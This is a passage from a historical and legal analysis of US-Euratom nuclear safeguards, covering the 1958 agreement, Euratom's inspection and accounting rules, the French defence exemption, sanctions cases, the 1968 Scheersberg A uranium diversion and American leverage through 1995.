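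Without the duty to measure, the last item on the list, the inspectors would only have been comparing one set of the operator's figures with another. The storage rule is also useful, because separated plutonium in storage is the easiest material to divert, and keeping it in fewer places gives inspectors fewer places to watch. The rule's weakness is its exception for material in current use, since a laboratory can describe a good deal of plutonium that way.

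The parties recorded their understanding that these principles were based on the IAEA Statute, Euratom's own treaty and the fuller American agreements, whose rules on access were already much alike. A critic of the arrangement therefore had to argue about who employed the inspectors. The annex does not specify how many inspectors there should be, how often they should visit or how large a discrepancy should cause alarm, so a system could comply fully and still be too weak to catch anyone. The American agreements and the IAEA Statute had also left these details open, but left them to a body that was not itself under suspicion.

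### The letters of June 1958

The word "verification" comes from the June letters, which also contain the phrase "mutually approved scientific methods". It does not appear in Article XI, Article XII or Annex B. According to the report Lay circulated, the letters applied to nuclear material that either side received from the other and to fissionable material derived from it.

The letters did not name any verification methods. Automatic equipment was a likely candidate, because the same report mentions an American feasibility study of tamper-proof instruments that might reduce the number of inspectors needed. Such instruments would have suited both parties, since they could reassure Washington without putting an American official in the plant. But the verification concerned the effectiveness of Euratom's system, so the Americans could ask whether its method of accounting for plutonium was sound.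 The letters are less clear about whether they could ask to weigh the plutonium in a given store.

In its 1960 briefing paper, the U.S. Department of State nevertheless told its congressional witnesses that the United States had "the right to verify the operations of this system". Read together with the letters, the agreement did give the United States this right, but the United States could exercise it only by methods that Euratom had approved, a condition the paper does not mention.

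By June, Euratom had also promised to discuss transferring safeguards to the IAEA. This went further than the November text, in which the agency might at most be "asked to assist", but the agreement did not include the promise.

### Comparison with a standard agreement

The table sets the Euratom terms beside those that an ordinary buyer of an American power reactor accepted.

| | Standard US agreement | Euratom agreement |
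|---|---|---|
| Approving designs | The United States has a say in the design of plants | The Euratom Commission approves designs for safeguards; the AEC shares only in the technical and economic review of reactors |
| Records | Operators keep them and American inspectors may examine them | Operators keep them and the Euratom Commission may demand them |
| Entering plants to inspect | American inspectors, at any time | Euratom inspectors, at any time |
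| Transfers | The United States must consent to any transfer to a third country | The United States must consent to transfers out of the Community, but not between its members |
| Reprocessing | The United States has a say in where it happens | The AEC offers to do it, but Euratom may use other plants |
| Stopping supply | The United States may end the agreement after a breach and recover the material | The United States may end the programme if the safeguards are not satisfactory, with no stated right to recover the material |

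The change had its most serious consequences in reprocessing. The AEC promised to reprocess the Community's fuel at its American prices. Nobody was to alter the form or content of the spent fuel before delivery, so no one could extract plutonium on the way. However, the rule allowed delivery "to other facilities" and did not require American approval of them. The United States had also promised technical advice on the design of future European reprocessing plants, the most sensitive plants in the fuel cycle, and would leave their inspection to Euratom.

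### Fuel for an Italian reactor

The Italian company SENN (Società Elettronucleare Nazionale) was planning a power station on the Garigliano river, between Rome and Naples, with World Bank financing. Six American and three British firms submitted bids, and General Electric won with a reactor that ran on enriched uranium.

SENN could have obtained American fuel without Euratom, because a full power-reactor agreement between the United States and Italy had come into force in the first half of 1958, with the usual terms. But the joint programme offered cheaper credit and guarantees on the fuel, and it was open to reactors already in planning. The Euratom agreement left existing treaties with member states in place, but allowed Italy and the United States to modify theirs so that a project could move to the joint programme. SENN's plant joined. The reactor, fuel and country would have been the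 same under either treaty, but the choice of treaty determined who would inspect the plant.

To enter the programme, a company like SENN sent its proposal to the Euratom Commission. The AEC and Euratom jointly judged the reactor's technical and economic merits, but Euratom alone decided whether the design allowed effective safeguards. The company also had to estimate how much uranium-235 it would need and how much plutonium it would make over twenty years. On the application form, it had to list these quantities at six-month intervals, divided into material in storage, in fabrication, in processing, in transit and in the reactor. The AEC wanted the estimates for planning, but it could also later compare them with the actual quantities.

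The AEC then sold the uranium to the Community, which passed it on through its supply agency but kept the title, so SENN would burn fuel it never owned. Any factory in the Community that turned the uranium into fuel elements also came under Annex B, with its own records and visits from Euratom's inspectors.

The hearing record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy contains a worked example, included to explain the fuel guarantees, for a reactor producing 515 megawatts of heat, close to the size of SENN's. The reactor runs for the equivalent of 292 days a year at full power and generates about 150,000 megawatt-days of heat. Each tonne of fuel yields 10,000 megawatt-days before it comes out, so the reactor uses about 15 tonnes a year. The discharged uranium contains five grams of plutonium per kilogram. The reactor therefore produces about 74 kilograms of plutonium a year, or nine times the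 IAEA's significant quantity.

Such plants, with a total capacity of a million kilowatts, would have produced between 400 and 500 kilograms of plutonium a year. This is about twice the output of modern reactors of the same capacity, because operators in 1958 expected to remove the fuel earlier, before it had burned as much of its own plutonium. At that rate the programme would have reached the AEC's purchase ceiling of 4,100 kilograms in eight to ten years.

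While the reactor ran, SENN kept the operating records, and Euratom's inspectors could visit at any time. Every applicant also had to give representatives of the US AEC access "at all reasonable times" to the power plant and its associated facilities to collect technical and economic data. Operators had to send both commissions quarterly reports that covered the loading and unloading of fuel.

This provision is hard to reconcile with the European objection to American officials in European plants. Buyers had to share their operating data, but not their manufacturing know-how, in exchange for cheap credit and guaranteed fuel. An American engineer studying fuel performance might well notice if fuel elements were missing, but he had no right to count them to check for losses or to follow them to a reprocessing plant outside the programme.

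SENN's spent fuel could go to the United States, where the AEC would dissolve it, measure the plutonium and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, return it to the Community. This measurement would have been the Americans' best check on the Italian records, because they would have made it themselves. If the fuel went to a European plant instead, Euratom's inspectors would measure the plutonium.

The separated plutonium could then move to a laboratory in France without American consent. A shipment to Spain would have needed that consent, which the United States could give because it had a separate agreement with Spain. Unused plutonium had to go into a Euratom store.

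If two kilograms were missing at the end of the year, Euratom's inspectors would have to ask SENN for an explanation. The agreement did not oblige them to tell the United States, which would have to learn of the loss from its consultations in Brussels or from a discrepancy in the quarterly reports.

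## How Euratom inspects plants in its member states

If SENN lost two kilograms of plutonium, Euratom would probably learn of it first from SENN, because operators weigh the material, keep the books and report the figures. Inspectors then compare those figures with what they find in the plant. The rules come from Chapter VII (Articles 77 to 85) of the Euratom treaty, whose current wording appears in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). They have changed little in substance since 1957. Article 85 lets the Council, where the member governments sit, adapt the procedures by unanimous vote without a new treaty, but Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, notes that the Council has never used it.

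The changes have come through regulations, which spell out the treaty's general duties. The Euratom Commission issued the first two in 1959. Regulation 7 required operators to declare the design of their plants, and Regulation 8 required them to keep accounts and report their stocks. (Ozga dates Regulation 8 to 1960, but the Community's official journal printed it on 29 May 1959.) Euratom did not set up its inspectorate until May 1960, fifteen months after the American agreement took effect. The delay probably did little harm, because the power stations in the joint programme were still years from running. By the end of 1960 the inspectors had visited every member state that had nuclear installations.

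The European Commission took over the inspectorate in 1967. It replaced both regulations with *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976), after the Community had reached its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and later replaced that with Regulation 302/2005. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced the 2005 regulation on 6 July 2025, although operators will keep using most of the old reporting forms until October 2028. In its notice of the change, the European Commission (2025) said that a 2022 evaluation had found the 2005 rules successful but gradually less effective, mostly because technology had changed. The new rules require less of people who hold small amounts of material and more of those who design complex plants.

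All of these regulations bind the operators directly. National authorities have little more than the right to be informed and consulted. Södersten found that a member state does not need its own safeguards authority. Sweden and Finland have kept theirs, while Germany and Spain have no separate one. A German fuel factory therefore sends its accounts straight to the inspectorate in Luxembourg.

### Use as declared

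Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its "intended uses as declared by the users", and that the Community keeps the safeguards promises it has made to outside suppliers and international organisations.

The first check is whether the user put the material to its declared use. An operator who declares that uranium is for a power station and uses it there passes, but so would a government that declared it for weapons and used it for weapons. Vassanelli (1969), in *Euratom*, drew this conclusion from Article 84, which forbids the inspectors to discriminate according to the purpose of the material. He added that a state would apparently be in breach if it declared a military use and then switched to a peaceful one without telling the Commission. This is a fair reading, though it sounds absurd, because the treaty had to accommodate a member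 building a bomb. The IAEA, by contrast, looks for diversion to weapons or other military purposes.

The second check covered the American ban on military use. Euratom had promised the United States in 1958 to uphold this ban, so its inspectors had to confirm that American fuel was used as declared and not for military purposes. For French uranium in the same plant, they only had to confirm that it was used as France had declared.

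Inspectors cannot tell American uranium from French by looking at it, so operators have to record the difference in their accounts. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, they mark material that is subject to a supplier's conditions with an obligation code. They may mix it with other material unless the supplier's agreement forbids this, and the code then applies to a proportional share of the mixture. If a plant blends 60 kilograms of uranium under an American obligation with 40 kilograms under none, the American code applies to 60 per cent of the product and to the same share of the waste and losses. An operator may also ask the Commission to exchange the codes of two batches, provided they match in quantity, enrichment and form.

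The American label therefore applies to an amount of uranium rather than to particular atoms. This is reasonable, since one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 per cent is as useful to a bomb-maker as another. But a supplier's assurance then depends entirely on the accounts, because there may be no separate stock of American fuel to inspect.

### From the first drawings to the monthly report

Euratom's inspection work starts before a plant exists. Article 78 requires anyone setting up a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical characteristics. For large plants, the current regulation requires a preliminary declaration as soon as the operator has settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The questionnaire for a reactor has 59 numbered items, including the routes that fuel will take through the building, the accuracy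 of each measuring instrument and the places where inspectors could fit cameras and seals. If the operator later wants to alter the access to a store, it must tell the Commission at least 20 days before work begins, so that inspectors know about every entrance they may need to seal.

The treaty requires only a declaration for most plants, but the Commission must approve the chemical techniques used in reprocessing. Annex B of the American agreement went further by requiring the Euratom Commission to approve the design of any plant that handled American material.

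Once it has the plant's design, the Commission issues a decision setting out the plant's "particular safeguard provisions". The decision divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and count what is inside. It also fixes the measuring points and how often the operator must take stock. Ozga considers the Commission's power to decide these provisions a strength, because the IAEA has to negotiate the equivalent document with the state. The difference is real but limited, because the Commission must consult the operator and the government closely, and it installs cameras and seals under arrangements the operator has agreed to.

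Article 79 requires operators to keep records that show at any time what the plant should contain, along with the evidence behind the figures, such as shipping documents, calibration data and laboratory results. They must keep these records for at least five years after the material has gone.

Operators base their reports on their records. They must send a statement of stock changes within 15 days of the end of each month, even if there were none. They take a physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last, and report the result within 30 days. If they believe material has gone missing, they must send a special report without delay.

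Monthly reporting goes back to the early system. Ozga describes how the inspectorate then compared each plant's shipments with the receipts reported at the destination. This check is simple but strong, because a company that wants to hide a theft in transit needs an accomplice at the destination. If the destination is in another member state, the accomplice will probably answer to a different government.

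International transfers above a threshold of one "effective kilogram" also need advance notice. This unit adjusts the weight of nuclear material for its usefulness in weapons. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, and natural uranium counts at a ten-thousandth of its weight. One effective kilogram is a kilogram of plutonium, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, about 1,100 kilograms enriched to 3 per cent, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Exporters must notify the Commission at least eight working days before they pack the material. Where a supplier such as the United States has a right of consent, the shipment cannot leave until the Commission confirms that the supplier has agreed.

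Article 80 of the treaty allows the Commission to require operators to deposit surplus plutonium and enriched uranium in stores that it can supervise, and Annex B had made such deposits obligatory for American material. Södersten lists Article 80 among the provisions that the Commission does not apply, so separated plutonium has stayed in the operators' own stores. The rule was always weaker than it looked, because owners could have their deposits back "forthwith" on request.

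### Working out a material balance

Consider a factory that makes plutonium fuel. It starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 190. At the end of the year the staff stop work, measure everything in the building and find 1,008 kilograms. The report to the Commission sets the figures out like this:

| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 1,000 |
| Receipts | +200 |
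| Shipments | −190 |
| Book inventory at the end | 1,010 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 1,008 |
| Material unaccounted for | −2 |

The regulation defines material unaccounted for as the physical inventory minus the book inventory, so a negative figure means some material seems to be missing. Two kilograms of plutonium is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity. But any measurement of a tonne of plutonium spread over powders, pellets, scrap and dust will contain some error, and the question is whether that error alone could explain the gap.

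Suppose that the factory measures its stocks with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.1 per cent and its shipments and receipts with one of 0.2 per cent. That is about 1 kilogram for each of the two inventories and 0.4 kilograms for each of the two flows. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.0² + 1.0² + 0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.5 kilograms

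The missing two kilograms are about 1.3 standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, a factory that had lost nothing would still report an apparent loss of two kilograms or more about one year in ten. An inspector would ask questions about the loss but could not call it a theft. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at about 4.6 kilograms.

A thief could therefore take two kilograms a year and stay below the alarm threshold each time, but repeated losses in the same direction are much more suspicious than any single one. Each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so errors in the intermediate inventories cancel out of a five-year balance, and only errors in the flows accumulate. The combined error over five years is about 1.9 kilograms, while the total loss is ten kilograms.

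The method fails if measurement is poor. With an error of 1 per cent on the stocks, the combined error for one year rises to about 14 kilograms, and a thief could remove enough plutonium for a bomb without the loss showing in the balance. Big plants have the same problem even with good measurement, because a small percentage of a large stock is still several kilograms. Reactors are much easier to check because their fuel comes in sealed, numbered assemblies that an inspector can count, and none should be missing.

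All this depends on the operator reporting figures honestly. A dishonest operator could exaggerate the measurement errors to make a loss look normal, so the regulation requires records of how the staff estimated those errors and tested the balance. The operator could also fill a container with something other than the declared material, which only an independent measurement would detect.

### Inspectors and the right of entry

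Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives the inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need. Before an inspector's first assignment in a country, the Commission must consult its government, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits there. The government may send an escort, who must not delay the inspector. Södersten finds these powers stronger than the Commission's powers over cartels, since the inspectors need no suspicion of wrongdoing before they visit.

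On site, Euratom inspectors check operators' accounting records against the nuclear material itself. The UK Government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, written as Britain prepared to leave Euratom, describes portable and fixed measuring equipment, cameras and seals at large installations and simpler methods at small ones. According to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, inspectors in Luxembourg review thousands of hours of camera footage to confirm that operators have used the material as declared.

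The number of inspectors has fallen. Södersten cites a 2003 legal handbook that put it at roughly 200, with about 2,000 inspections a year. In 2014 there were 161 inspectors and 1,234 inspections, and in 2016 a little over 130 inspectors and 1,167 inspections, nearly a tenth of them unannounced. The system then covered around 700 installations, so the average one had fewer than two visits a year, though sensitive ones had far more. Better cameras and data checks explain some of the decline, and plants that have shut down need less attention. The figures show that Euratom now depends more on instruments and on what operators report, but not that it has become worse at its job.

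Euratom inspectors may work in their own countries, which the IAEA does not allow, so a French inspector can check a French plant. Several member states wanted this because they preferred to be inspected by their own nationals. A sceptic will see this as self-inspection, although the inspectors are permanent officials whose careers depend on the Commission rather than on their home governments.

If someone refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure that the inspectors get in. No American agreement gave inspectors a comparable power; an American official who was refused entry could only report it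 to Washington. Euratom's weakness is that it has no police, so if a government were itself hiding something, the Commission would have to ask that same government to let the inspectors in.

### The French exemption

Under Article 84, safeguards may not extend to defence material that is "in the course of being specially processed" or that, after such processing, is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption covers material at these stages and does not mention plants. Vassanelli complained that the article does not define when special processing begins or ends, and he doubted that scientists would agree on this. He asked what happens to defence material that leaves the military establishment or is stored there without an operational plan. He suspected that the governments had left these questions open because they could not agree on the answers.

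The scope of the defence exemption in Article 84 mattered at two French sites. At Marcoule, on the Rhône, reactors made plutonium for the bomb while also supplying electricity, and a chemical plant separated the plutonium from the spent fuel. At Pierrelatte, further up the river, France built the enrichment plant for its weapons programme. On a narrow reading of the exemption, Euratom could have inspected much of both sites. Uranium in a reactor that also produces electricity is not obviously undergoing special processing for defence, and Article 78 requires anyone who sets up a plant to declare its design, whatever the plant is for.

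The French government did not accept that reading and kept Euratom's inspectors away from its military work. According to Ozga, it had assured the National Assembly before the treaty existed that Euratom would never control more than a fifth of the country's nuclear programme. She adds that the Commission's right to information on the design of every plant, civil or military, existed in theory but not in practice.

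France had some grounds for its position. Britain had stayed out of Euratom partly because by 1955 it could not easily separate its civil and military programmes. A country with weapons will not let foreign inspectors measure the output of its weapons plants, and a Commission that insisted would have risked losing France altogether. But the concession seriously weakened inspection, because mixed plants are where civil material could be diverted to a weapons programme.

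The law eventually moved towards the French view. In 2005 the Court of Justice decided a case about Jason, a small reactor that the British navy had used for training at Greenwich. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, argued that Article 84 exempts only the defence material it describes, so the treaty must cover the rest. The Court disagreed and held that the treaty does not apply to military uses at all. Södersten writes that the exemption in Article 84 seems to have lost its significance as a result.

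The current regulation, which the European Commission drafted after that ruling, excludes any installation, part of an installation or material that France has assigned to defence. The Commission and France agree on the procedures for material and plants that France might assign to defence later. If a plant handles civil and military material at the same time, the operator must account for all the civil material but may leave out design details for national security reasons. Other members must notify the Commission of larger shipments to France, and French operators must do so for shipments the other way, as though the material were crossing the Community's outer border.

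These rules give inspectors strong control over civil material in French plants, which matters because France has so much of it. But France decides what is civil, and an inspector who suspects that a building is mislabelled has no clear right to enter and check.

### Sanctions on companies

When inspectors find a breach, the Commission can act against the member state or the company. Under Article 82, it may order the state to end the breach by a deadline. If the state does not comply, the Commission or another member state can go straight to the Court, without first giving the government a formal opinion and time to answer, as the usual European procedure requires. If the government ignores the judgment, the Court can fine it, a power added by the Maastricht treaty in the 1990s.

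Article 83 provides four sanctions against companies, in rising order of severity: a warning, the withdrawal of financial or technical help, administration by an outside person or board for up to four months, and the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material. It does not provide for fines. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. Taking away the material would close a power station, so this sanction is about as hard to use as the American threat to stop the joint programme. The milder sanctions let the Commission respond to ordinary faults, which the United States had no way to do under the 1958 agreement.

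The most severe sanction in the published cases was against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German company with a fuel factory at Lingen. According to Södersten, the company mistakenly exported nuclear material to its parent in the United States without telling the Commission in advance, and the shipment did not appear in its records. The company reported the error once it discovered it, but in August 1990 the Commission still put part of the company's operations under a board of administrators for four months.

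The company argued in court that an honest mistake was not a serious breach, that the breach was over, and that the material had never left the control of the company and its parent. It also called the penalty excessive for a firm that had cooperated. In 1993 the Court of Justice rejected every argument. It held that any infringement of the safeguards rules by a company is serious, even if it was unintentional or has ended.

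This was strict treatment for a shipment that went to a known owner in the country that had done most to demand safeguards. The Commission was punishing a failure of accounting, which was sensible because inspectors cannot tell whether a gap in the books is the result of wrongdoing until they have investigated. But the company, not the inspectors, had found the gap, and it might have stayed hidden for longer if the company had kept quiet.

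The other prominent case concerned Sellafield, the British reprocessing site on the Irish Sea. The Commission issued a warning to its operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, which sued in 2006, arguing among other things that the Commission had no power to impose the measures it had ordered. The company dropped the case in 2009, so the Court never ruled on that question. The Commission has issued several warnings, which are the mildest sanction, but has rarely imposed heavier ones.

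In both cases, the inspectorate was willing to embarrass large companies in large member states, which a body that merely protected its own industry would have avoided. But neither case involved a government that wanted to hide material. The German and British governments had no reason to risk a quarrel over safeguards to defend bad bookkeeping. A case in which they had such a reason would have been a much harder test.

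### The uranium that disappeared in 1968

In the worst known failure, a small West German chemical company bought about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from a Belgian supplier in 1968, supposedly for industrial use, and arranged for a firm in Milan to process it. In November the freighter *Scheersberg A* loaded the cargo at Antwerp in drums marked "Plumbat", which suggested a lead compound. The ship was bound for Genoa but never delivered the uranium there, and some weeks later it reached a Turkish port with an empty hold. According to most accounts, the cargo was transferred at sea to an Israeli vessel and went to Israel's reactor at Dimona, which made plutonium. Journalists reconstructed much of the story years later, and Israel has never confirmed it, so the details are less certain than the main events.

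The 200 tonnes of concentrate contained roughly 170 tonnes of uranium, or 17 effective kilograms, enough to supply a reactor of Dimona's type for years. Natural uranium needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

Euratom's controls had worked as designed until the ship sailed. The buyer had declared a peaceful use and a destination inside the Community, and the paperwork was in order. The loss eventually showed up in the accounts because no receipt in Milan matched the Belgian shipment, but by then the uranium had been gone for months. To stop the ship, someone would have had to question why a small chemical company suddenly wanted 200 tonnes of uranium.

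The present rules would only partly help. A shipment between Belgium and Italy still needs no advance notice, because operators must give it only for trade with France and with countries outside the Community. The monthly reports would show the mismatch within about two months. An operator who suspected a loss in transit would have to report it at once, but a buyer involved in the plot would not do so.

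No member government is known to have helped the buyers, so the critics' worst fear, that the bloc would conspire to divert material, did not come true. But the Community had lost enough uranium to matter to a weapons programme, and it kept the loss from the public for about eight years, until 1977, while the IAEA and others were being asked to trust its inspections.

Kilb, writing as a Euratom official, credits the Commission's powers of inspection, prosecution and sanction with the fact that no major case of diversion has been detected since 1958. The *Scheersberg A* affair makes this hard to accept without qualification, unless ore concentrate is considered too far from a weapon for its diversion to count as major. The record is better for plutonium and enriched uranium, as nobody has shown that a significant quantity of either left a Euratom plant for a bomb in breach of its declared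 use. This is partly because of how diversion is defined. The plutonium that France made for its weapons was never under Euratom's safeguards, so its use in them does not count as diversion.

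## How far the United States could check Euratom's work

In June 1960 the State Department told its congressional witnesses that the United States had the right to verify Euratom's system, and called the Community's reporting full and satisfactory. Euratom had set up its inspectorate only the month before, so nobody could have had much evidence for that judgement. Ozga reports that in the early years companies filed their reports late, incomplete or not at all.

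### Meetings at headquarters

The argument over access began before Euratom had any inspectors. Ozga writes that Euratom manoeuvred to keep the American evaluation at its own headquarters. The agreement's loose wording on visits gave the Americans little ground to object. For the manoeuvring, Ozga cites a summary of joint discussions on carrying out the agreement, dated 31 March 1959, six weeks after it took effect, and a memorandum that Stanley Cleveland sent to Philip Farley in April 1962.

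Ozga's account of what the Americans could see of Euratom's work relies on an October 1964 memorandum by Dixon Hoyle of the AEC's Division of International Affairs. Hoyle wrote it for the Office of Science and Technology, which advised the president. AEC staff could examine and validate information about Euratom's safeguards techniques, but Euratom did not let them read the records or its inspectors' reports. It also refused to let them visit plants to compare the material there with the amount in the books, saying this would infringe its sovereignty.

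An American visitor to Brussels could learn how Euratom was supposed to inspect a factory, but not whether it had done so properly. In the earlier example of the plutonium factory whose books showed 1,010 kilograms and whose staff found 1,008, he could learn how Euratom worked out the difference, what instruments its inspectors carried and how large a loss would make them investigate. He could not learn that two kilograms were missing, because that was in the inspection report, which he could not see. He also could not confirm that the other 1,008 were there, because that would have required measuring them at the factory.

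The United States could not send its own inspectors, and this mattered most in France. According to Ozga, the United States had concluded that Euratom would have to keep activities under American agreements physically separate from those that served a weapons programme. Such a separation is hard to maintain, and the Americans depended on Euratom's inspectors to check it, but France kept those inspectors out of its military plants.

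By 1964 the Europeans' demand for equal treatment with the major powers had also weakened somewhat. The United States had volunteered four of its civil reactors for IAEA inspection, and in August 1964 it added the much larger Yankee power station, which could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg reported in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1965 hearings, published as *International Agreements for Cooperation*, that IAEA inspectors had visited Yankee three times, twice without warning either the government or the plant's managers. The offer was limited because the Americans chose the reactors and kept their weapons plants closed, and the Soviet Union had not opened any of its facilities. Still, the United States was admitting foreign inspectors without notice, while Euratom would not show the AEC its inspection reports.

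### What the AEC concluded

Ozga writes that by 1967 the AEC had decided it could not evaluate the effectiveness of Euratom's safeguards. Her sources are an article in *The Economist* of 25 March 1967, headed "Nuclear Narks", and a paper that Allan McKnight published with the Carnegie Endowment in 1970. She does not cite an AEC document. McKnight had been inspector general of the IAEA, Euratom's rival, in the 1960s. The article appeared while governments were arguing over who should inspect Europe under the planned non-proliferation treaty.

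The conclusion is nevertheless easy to believe, because it follows from what Hoyle had described three years earlier. Someone who cannot read the inspection reports or visit the stocks cannot tell whether inspectors with a good manual are doing good work. Hoyle was also writing inside the government, for a reader who had no vote on the AEC's budget or Euratom's future, and so had less reason to exaggerate. But the AEC reportedly found only that it could not tell whether the system worked, not that the system had failed.

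Seaborg's prepared statement to the Joint Committee in April 1965, six months after Hoyle's memorandum, did not mention Euratom. He told the committee that every supplier had to require "consistent and credible safeguards". He listed twenty countries that had agreed to IAEA inspection of what they received from the United States, none of them in the Community. Twelve had already signed three-way agreements that transferred American inspection duties to the IAEA. The United States was therefore replacing its own inspectors with international ones almost everywhere except in the six Community countries, which had neither American nor IAEA inspectors.

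### What the exchanges were worth

The United States deliberately made an exception for Euratom. *IAEA Safeguards* (Erlewine, 1962), a record sent to Washington, describes a meeting on 10 October 1962 at which American officials told Euratom about a plan to make other customers accept IAEA inspection. The officials said at the start that they were not considering the plan for Euratom or its members, and asked for comments. They also asked Van Helmont, the director of Euratom's safeguards, what he thought of the IAEA's technical competence. He said he could not judge it but doubted that the agency could balance its staff against its workload.

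Nobody at the meeting asked Van Helmont about his own inspections, but the meeting was about something else, so this proves little by itself. His colleague Foch's remark about Canada is stronger evidence. Euratom's 1959 agreement with Canada provided for consultations on safeguards much like those promised to the United States, but Foch said the two sides had not implemented these provisions "in any effective way". Canada, another friendly supplier, had apparently received even less than the Americans.

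Some evidence points the other way. Erlewine, the AEC's senior representative at the American mission to the European Communities in Brussels, dealt with Euratom constantly. Meyers (1960), in *U.S.-Euratom Relations*, reported that officials across the Euratom Commission valued their friendly and helpful contacts with AEC staff in Washington and at the American national laboratories. People in such frequent contact hear about each other's problems. A safeguards director who had to explain his methods to American specialists also had a reason to keep them respectable.

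This gave Washington some assurance, probably more than the formal consultations did. However, the contacts Meyers described were mainly about research and development, and neither he nor Erlewine mentions the Americans using them to confirm an inspector's findings. The AEC could reasonably believe that Euratom's staff were competent and meant well, but it had to take their results on trust, which the right to verify was meant to avoid.

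### The threat to stop supply

Article XII still let the Americans end the joint programme if they were dissatisfied, but in 1960 the programme barely existed. The fear of an energy shortage that followed the Suez crisis had passed, and the first invitation for reactor proposals produced only one firm proposal, from SENN in Italy. The AEC closed that phase of the programme without adding another.

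On 9 December 1960 Meyers, the first secretary of the American mission, met Euratom's president, Étienne Hirsch, at a reception. Hirsch said that the programme's terms did not fit the state of nuclear power in Europe, and wondered whether both sides should renounce the agreement and start over. He pointed out that even SENN's contract, though complete in detail, was still unsigned. Meyers argued for keeping the programme, calling it an insurance policy that at least gave Euratom fuel, a guaranteed price for its plutonium and reprocessing at prices that others probably could not match. Because the United States had to persuade Euratom to keep the agreement, it could not put much pressure on Euratom by threatening to withdraw.

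Meanwhile, the United States was extending the arrangement. The Additional Agreement for Cooperation, signed on 11 June 1960 and in force from 25 July, supplied nuclear material for use outside the joint programme. Most of it was for Italy's national programme, with small amounts for Euratom's research. AEC staff had negotiated a much larger agreement, but the commissioners cut it back to projects already under way so that Congress could approve it that session. In December Euratom officials were still waiting for the legislation needed to carry it out, and some already wanted to expand the agreement.

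The Additional Agreement widened the area that American inspectors would not enter. Italy could have requested fuel under its own agreement with the United States, which would have given the Americans a right of inspection. It asked through Euratom instead, and the State Department welcomed the decision as a sign of support for the Community. France was then in dispute with Euratom over whether members could go on making separate agreements. It wanted fuel for Rapsodie, an experimental reactor, and the United States offered to supply it either through Euratom or under a separate agreement once France and Euratom had settled the matter. The choice affected who would inspect a French reactor, but the department treated it as a constitutional question for the Europeans.

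As more American-fuelled reactors came into service, a halt in supply would have hurt Europe more, but it would also have been harder to limit to one country, because the condition in Article XII applied to the Community's system as a whole. Doubts about a French laboratory could have led to a fuel cut-off at an Italian power station, and the other five governments would have had good reason to side with France. The State Department would also have had to recommend halting supply to a Community it had spent years promoting.

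### Congress demands a say over reprocessing

In 1978 Congress tried to use the supply of fuel as leverage. Four years earlier India had exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and reprocessing had become the main American worry. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists the conditions that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 sets for customers. Customers must get American approval before they reprocess American fuel, and safeguards on transferred material must be permanent. Customers without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and the United States must be able to demand its material back if one of them tests a bomb or abandons its agreement with the IAEA.

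The Act also set a test for approving reprocessing in new plants. American officials had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the diverting country could turn the plutonium into a bomb. For plants that had already reprocessed power-reactor fuel, officials only had to attempt to ensure such warning. Separated plutonium is close to being usable in a weapon, so the warning might come only weeks ahead, and a strict official could have refused approval for almost any new plant.

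In 1958 the United States had given up any say over where Euratom reprocessed American fuel. France and Britain, the latter a Community member since 1973, ran large reprocessing businesses and were planning bigger ones. The Community objected that the case-by-case approval the Americans wanted would let the United States decide European energy policy, and would rewrite a contract that had years to run. The United States replied, in effect, that it could not ask Japan to accept a condition from which it excused Europe. That same summer, in August 1978, Japan had to ask for American approval to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, while a utility inside the Community could send American fuel to the same British plant without asking.

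Congress had foreseen the difficulty and had written a temporary exemption into the Act. Exports to Euratom could continue for thirty days, and then until March 1980 if the Community agreed to renegotiate. The Community did not answer within the thirty days, so the United States stopped licensing fuel exports to it from April until July, when the member governments agreed to talk, without committing to any changes. After March 1980 the president could extend the exemption a year at a time if he determined that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or security. Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton did so every year until 1995.

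These extensions are the best evidence of how effective the threat to stop supply was. A three-month stoppage led Euratom to promise to negotiate. After that, the law would have cut Euratom off unless the president intervened, and four presidents all did so. They acted partly out of deference to allies. But Western Europe had also built its own enrichment plants in the 1970s and could buy from the Soviet Union, so a lasting embargo would have driven away American suppliers' customers and reduced what influence Washington still had.

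### The agreement of 1995

The exemption could last only as long as the agreement it applied to, which was due to expire at the end of 1995. The two sides signed a replacement on 7 November, but it did not take effect until 12 April 1996, so for more than three months the United States had no agreement under which it could license reactor fuel for the Community.

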